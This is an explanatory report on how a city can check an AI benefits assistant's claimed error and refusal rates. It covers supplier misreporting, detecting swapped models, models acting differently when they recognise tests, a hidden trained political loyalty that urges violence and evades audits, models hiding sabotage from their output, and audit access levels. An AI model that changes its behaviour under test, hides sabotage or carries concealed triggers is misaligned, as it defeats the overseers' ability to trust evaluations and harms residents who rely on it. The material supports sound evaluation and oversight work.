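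A failed check doesn't prove intent to mislead, since honest models are often badly calibrated. But the direction of the error is a useful clue, because Mirage makes a model underconfident, while Kotte's models were mostly overconfident.

If the assistant only writes "please call the helpline", there may be no confidence score to check. The tester can instead ask paired questions that differ only in who is asking, or grade the withheld answers. If nearly all the withheld answers for one group are right, low accuracy doesn't explain the abstentions.

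### Letting the supplier run the larger test

A supplier can also misreport its results. The obvious defence is to repeat the whole test, but in September 2026 Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, showed that an untrusted supplier can do most of the work. Let g be the gap between a rate the tester should accept and one the tester must reject. Telling them apart by ordinary testing takes on the order of 1/g² graded replies. The simplest version of the alternative has three steps:

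1. The tester chooses on the order of 1/g² inputs.
2. The supplier runs the model on all of them and sends back every grade.
3. The tester checks that the average matches the claim, then reruns and regrades on the order of 1/g of the inputs, chosen at random.

At g = 0.02, the supplier evaluates about 2,500 inputs and the tester about 50, ignoring constant factors. To see why so few are enough, suppose the supplier reports 75 wrong answers out of 2,500 (3%) when there were 125 (5%). It must have marked at least 50 wrong answers as right, or 2% of the total. A tester who regrades 149 answers at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false grade. The supplier must send its grades before it learns which ones the tester will check.

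The saving is smaller for rates near zero, where ordinary tests need fewer than 1/g² replies. For example, the earlier plan for claim A needed about 630 answers to distinguish 3% from 5%.

The supplier can't reduce the number of fresh real questions the tester has to collect. Depending on what residents ask, the same assistant could be wrong 3% of the time in one city and 5% in another. The supplier could send identical messages in both cases, so only the tester's own sample can show which error rate applies. Couteau and colleagues prove that telling two rates apart takes on the order of 1/g² questions, where g is the gap between them, when the rates are well away from 0% and 100%. This holds however long the tester and supplier interact. The tester still saves on running the model and grading its replies, which may be the expensive part if experts do the grading.

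Artificial questions avoid the work of sampling real ones. A generator turns a short random seed into a question, so either party can recreate any question from its seed. If a public lottery draws the seeds after the supplier has fixed the model, the supplier can run the large test once and any number of testers can check it.

The resulting certificate covers only the artificial questions. If their total variation distance from the real ones is τ, a simple rate can differ by up to τ. A rate among inputs that meet some condition can differ by up to 2τ / (β − τ), where β is the share of artificial inputs that meet it. Selective risk is a rate of this second kind, where the condition is that the assistant answers. At 70% coverage and a distance of 2%, selective risk could be 5.9 points higher on real questions, which is more than claim A's entire limit. The proof does not establish how large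 the distance is.

Disagreement between graders also increases the number of evaluations the method needs. If the supplier's and the tester's graders disagree on a share κ of right-or-wrong verdicts, the usable gap shrinks from g to g − 2κ. If g is 2 percentage points and κ is half a point, the supplier needs on the order of 10,000 evaluations instead of 2,500, and the tester needs on the order of 200 instead of 50. If κ is 1 point, no gap is left. The two Claude graders that Gupta and colleagues compared disagreed on 2.6% of replies, so with graders like those the gap would have to exceed 5.2 points.

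### Whether the tested model is the deployed one

Both kinds of proof apply to one fixed model, and residents may be using a different one. The simplest protection is *version pinning*, in which the contract names a dated version of the model, system prompt and filters, and the supplier agrees to run only that version until it gives notice. But the version name also needs checking, and the supplier may not know which model is running if it buys access from a reseller. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites a study of unofficial resellers in which about 45.8% of services failed an identity check. One service sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

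Several statistical tests look for substituted models using only the text of the replies. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) describes one for models with public weights. The tester runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising each of the service's replies would be if that model had written it. An unusual temperature or system prompt at an honest service changes how surprising all the replies are together, so the test first finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch. It then counts the replies that are still very surprising and compares the count with a limit based on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

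The test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, a test of 200 requests detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for less than $0.16 in fees. The test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. It never detected this substitute at 10% of requests, and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. This gap is serious because a supplier could easily make this swap by accident, by leaving an old version running on some of its servers.

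For models without public weights, *KBF* (2026) compares a suspect service with the official one, using questions at the edge of what the model knows. It caught all 155 substitutions in its main test and raised no false alarms on 16 honest controls, but that is too few controls to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 17%.

A positive result doesn't prove fraud. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that a different system prompt or decoding setting can make an unchanged model look like a substitute. The method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same model, because their numerical precision and software differed. A tester of claim B should still follow up such a flag, since these changes can alter refusals. A negative result isn't conclusive either, because researchers have tuned a weaker model to pass identity checks.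 A supplier that recognised the tester's account could also send the tester's requests to the right model and everyone else's to a cheaper one, so the tester should use ordinary accounts.

Suppliers sometimes change a model's behavior only for certain requests. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 would limit its help with some work on developing advanced AI models. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a commentary on LessWrong, the company planned to modify these requests and steer the model without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After protests, the company reversed the policy within 48 hours, and it now visibly passes such requests to an older model.

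Counting refusals would not have detected the original policy, because a deliberately weakened answer still looks like an answer. Even a tester who could recognise weakened answers would probably not have seen any, since a random sample of 1,000 requests would have had only about a 26% chance of including an affected request.

After an announced update, old test results stop applying. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that audit findings list their assumptions and lapse automatically when one stops being true. The benefits assistant should therefore be retested on fresh questions whenever its model version, system prompt, filter or benefits database changes. The city should also record failed attempts, because each new version a supplier submits is another chance of a wrongful pass.

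### When the model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who searched the transcripts for phrases like "this seems to be a test" would have concluded that awareness was falling.

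Removing such phrases doesn't necessarily remove the behaviour. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a certain coding style more often in apparent tests than in apparent real use. They then resampled the models' written reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The difference in how often the models used the style was still 7 points in one model and 65 in another.

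Awareness of being tested can substantially change a model's refusal rates. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models the same requests with and without a note stating that the conversation was a scored safety test. Across English and five Indian languages, the note raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 points and of harmless ones by 3.9. A note saying that a safety team would review the replies, without mentioning a test, raised refusals of harmful requests by 4.6 points more than a note about routine logging. If a model recognised a test of claim B, the supplier would therefore tend to look better on prohibited requests and worse on permitted ones. However, the models studied had 24 to 72 billion parameters and no reasoning mode, and being told about a test may affect a model more than suspecting one.

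Suspecting a test can also make a model less cautious. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it concludes that nothing real is at stake. What the model thinks the test is for also seems to matter. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), Qwen3-32B refused more often when its reasoning mentioned any kind of test than when it mentioned none. But its compliance rate was 24 to 46 points higher when it thought the user was testing its ability than when it thought the user was testing its limits.

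These last figures are correlations, as are those in *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models controlling simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested awareness, and in 39% of the others. In one episode, a model wrote in its reasoning that the scene was a simulation and that refusing might be correct, but it still carried out the hazardous task.

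Researchers with access to a model's internals can suppress its awareness of being tested and see what changes, but the results are hard to interpret. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found 5,000 neurons in QwQ-32B that were linked to reasoning about tests, and held their activity at the level seen on other text. Mentions of tests nearly disappeared and refusals fell, even in replies that would not have mentioned a test anyway. The loss of those mentions accounted for only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals.

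When Feng and colleagues preserved the neurons' direct contribution to refusal, refusals fell by about half as much. So a tester who suppresses awareness and sees fewer refusals can't assume that the model had been refusing because it recognised the test. The intervention may have damaged refusal directly.

### What awareness does to a clean result

Suppose the benefits assistant recognises a share a of the tester's prohibited requests as tests and refuses all of those. If it misses a share p of the rest, its miss rate in the test is (1 − a) × p. A clean result on 299 requests limits this product to 1%, not p itself. If a is 80%, p could be as high as 5%, and limiting it to 1% would take 1,497 clean requests. If the assistant recognises every test request, no number of clean requests can limit p.

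In practice, nobody knows a. The 80% figure for Opus 4.6 comes from different tests, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model mistakes real use for a test. The calculation also assumes that the requests the assistant doesn't recognise as tests are typical of live ones.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a test environment that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models considered whether they were being tested much less often there than in Petri, the open-source auditing tool it extends. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models tested could not reliably tell the environment's transcripts from those of real deployment. Still, in April 2026 UK AISI named evaluation awareness as an important limitation of its results.

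A cheaper option for the city is to use Garg and colleagues' method, sending each request with and without a note about testing. If the assistant refuses more often with the note, it behaves differently when told about a test, so ordinary test results may be too favourable. If the note makes no difference, testing may not affect the assistant's behaviour, or the assistant may have detected the test without the note.

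The other option is to grade replies the assistant has already given to real residents. As long as the city chooses the sample afterwards, there is no test for the assistant to detect. But prohibited requests are rare in live traffic, so caseworkers may have to read many conversations to find a few hundred of them.

### Hidden behaviour with an unknown trigger

A realistic test can still miss behaviour that appears only under a condition the tester hasn't thought of. To measure this, Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of an open-weight model to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views that would help this politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise it behaved normally, and it refused similar requests that would have helped other politicians.

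The trained behaviour appeared about 70% of the time when the right conditions were present, and in at most 2.5% of conversations that only resembled them. Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five techniques that used only prompts and replies, such as asking about hidden loyalties or writing the start of the model's answer for it. They repeated the audits with more inside knowledge each time.

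When the auditor didn't know which politician the model favoured, all five techniques failed on all three models, with no detections in 1,350 replies, though these came from far fewer prompts. Knowing what kind of user triggered the behaviour didn't help. Knowing the politician's name raised detection, but only to 17% for the best combination of technique and model. An automated auditor that held whole conversations also failed without the name.

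Claim B could be true of a model like this. If one prohibited request in 10,000 met the hidden condition, the assistant could comply with all of them, and they would make up only a hundredth of the 1% that the claim allows. A random sample of 299 prohibited requests would include at least one that met the condition about 3% of the time. The tester would need a separate claim about specific kinds of request, and would have to guess which kinds to name.

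Inspecting the training data was more effective. A model that rated training examples for signs of concern could pick out the harmful ones even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although it made more mistakes as harmful examples became rarer. Testers who can only send prompts cannot inspect the training data.

### What access testers have and what they could have

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the most advanced developers. Each higher level gives the auditor more access and leaves the company fewer ways to mislead the auditor. Their cost figures are loose estimates.

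| Level | Duration | Access | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions, their reasoning and output probabilities, with filters on or off | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, logs, part of the training data, staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud; anything outside the samples | $1 million or more |
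| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and training data, with authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and thought the top two levels might become feasible in 2027 with heavy investment.

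An AAL-1 auditor could check calibration for signs of Mirage, but would have to trust that the probabilities were genuine. AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors confirm that the model they tested is the one in use. They also see some of the training data, though it may not include the examples that created a hidden loyalty.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) is mainly about what evaluators should report. Under this guidance, evaluators should state the claim they tested, the exact system and safeguards, the budget, and the methods they used to draw out the behaviour. They should also explain how they checked for problems that could distort the result, including refusals, leaked test questions and evaluation awareness.

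According to the guidance, OpenAI has given two outside evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, access to its models' reasoning where they needed it since GPT-5. This access helped with a test of whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5's correct answers were reassuring, but Apollo found signs of awareness in the reasoning for 52% of the samples, compared with none in a version of the test without those consequences.

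Access to reasoning can also reveal misleading replies. In one set of tests, UK AISI found that in 65% of the cases where Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage it had already begun reasoning about, the model discussed sabotage in its reasoning but presented the work as harmless in its output. However, a model can respond to a test without writing anything about it in its reasoning. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators looking for deception now need access to the model's internals as well.

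The city would learn much more from a report that followed OpenAI's guidance than from most published claims, but the report wouldn't protect it from a supplier that lied about which system the evaluators had tested. The guidance also doesn't settle how outsiders should evaluate a model's tendency to misbehave.

Even an audit at the lowest assurance level would probably cost too much for a single benefits assistant. The city can get some of the same protection through its contract, by requiring notice of every change, access to logs of which model answered each request, and permission to test at any time from ordinary accounts.
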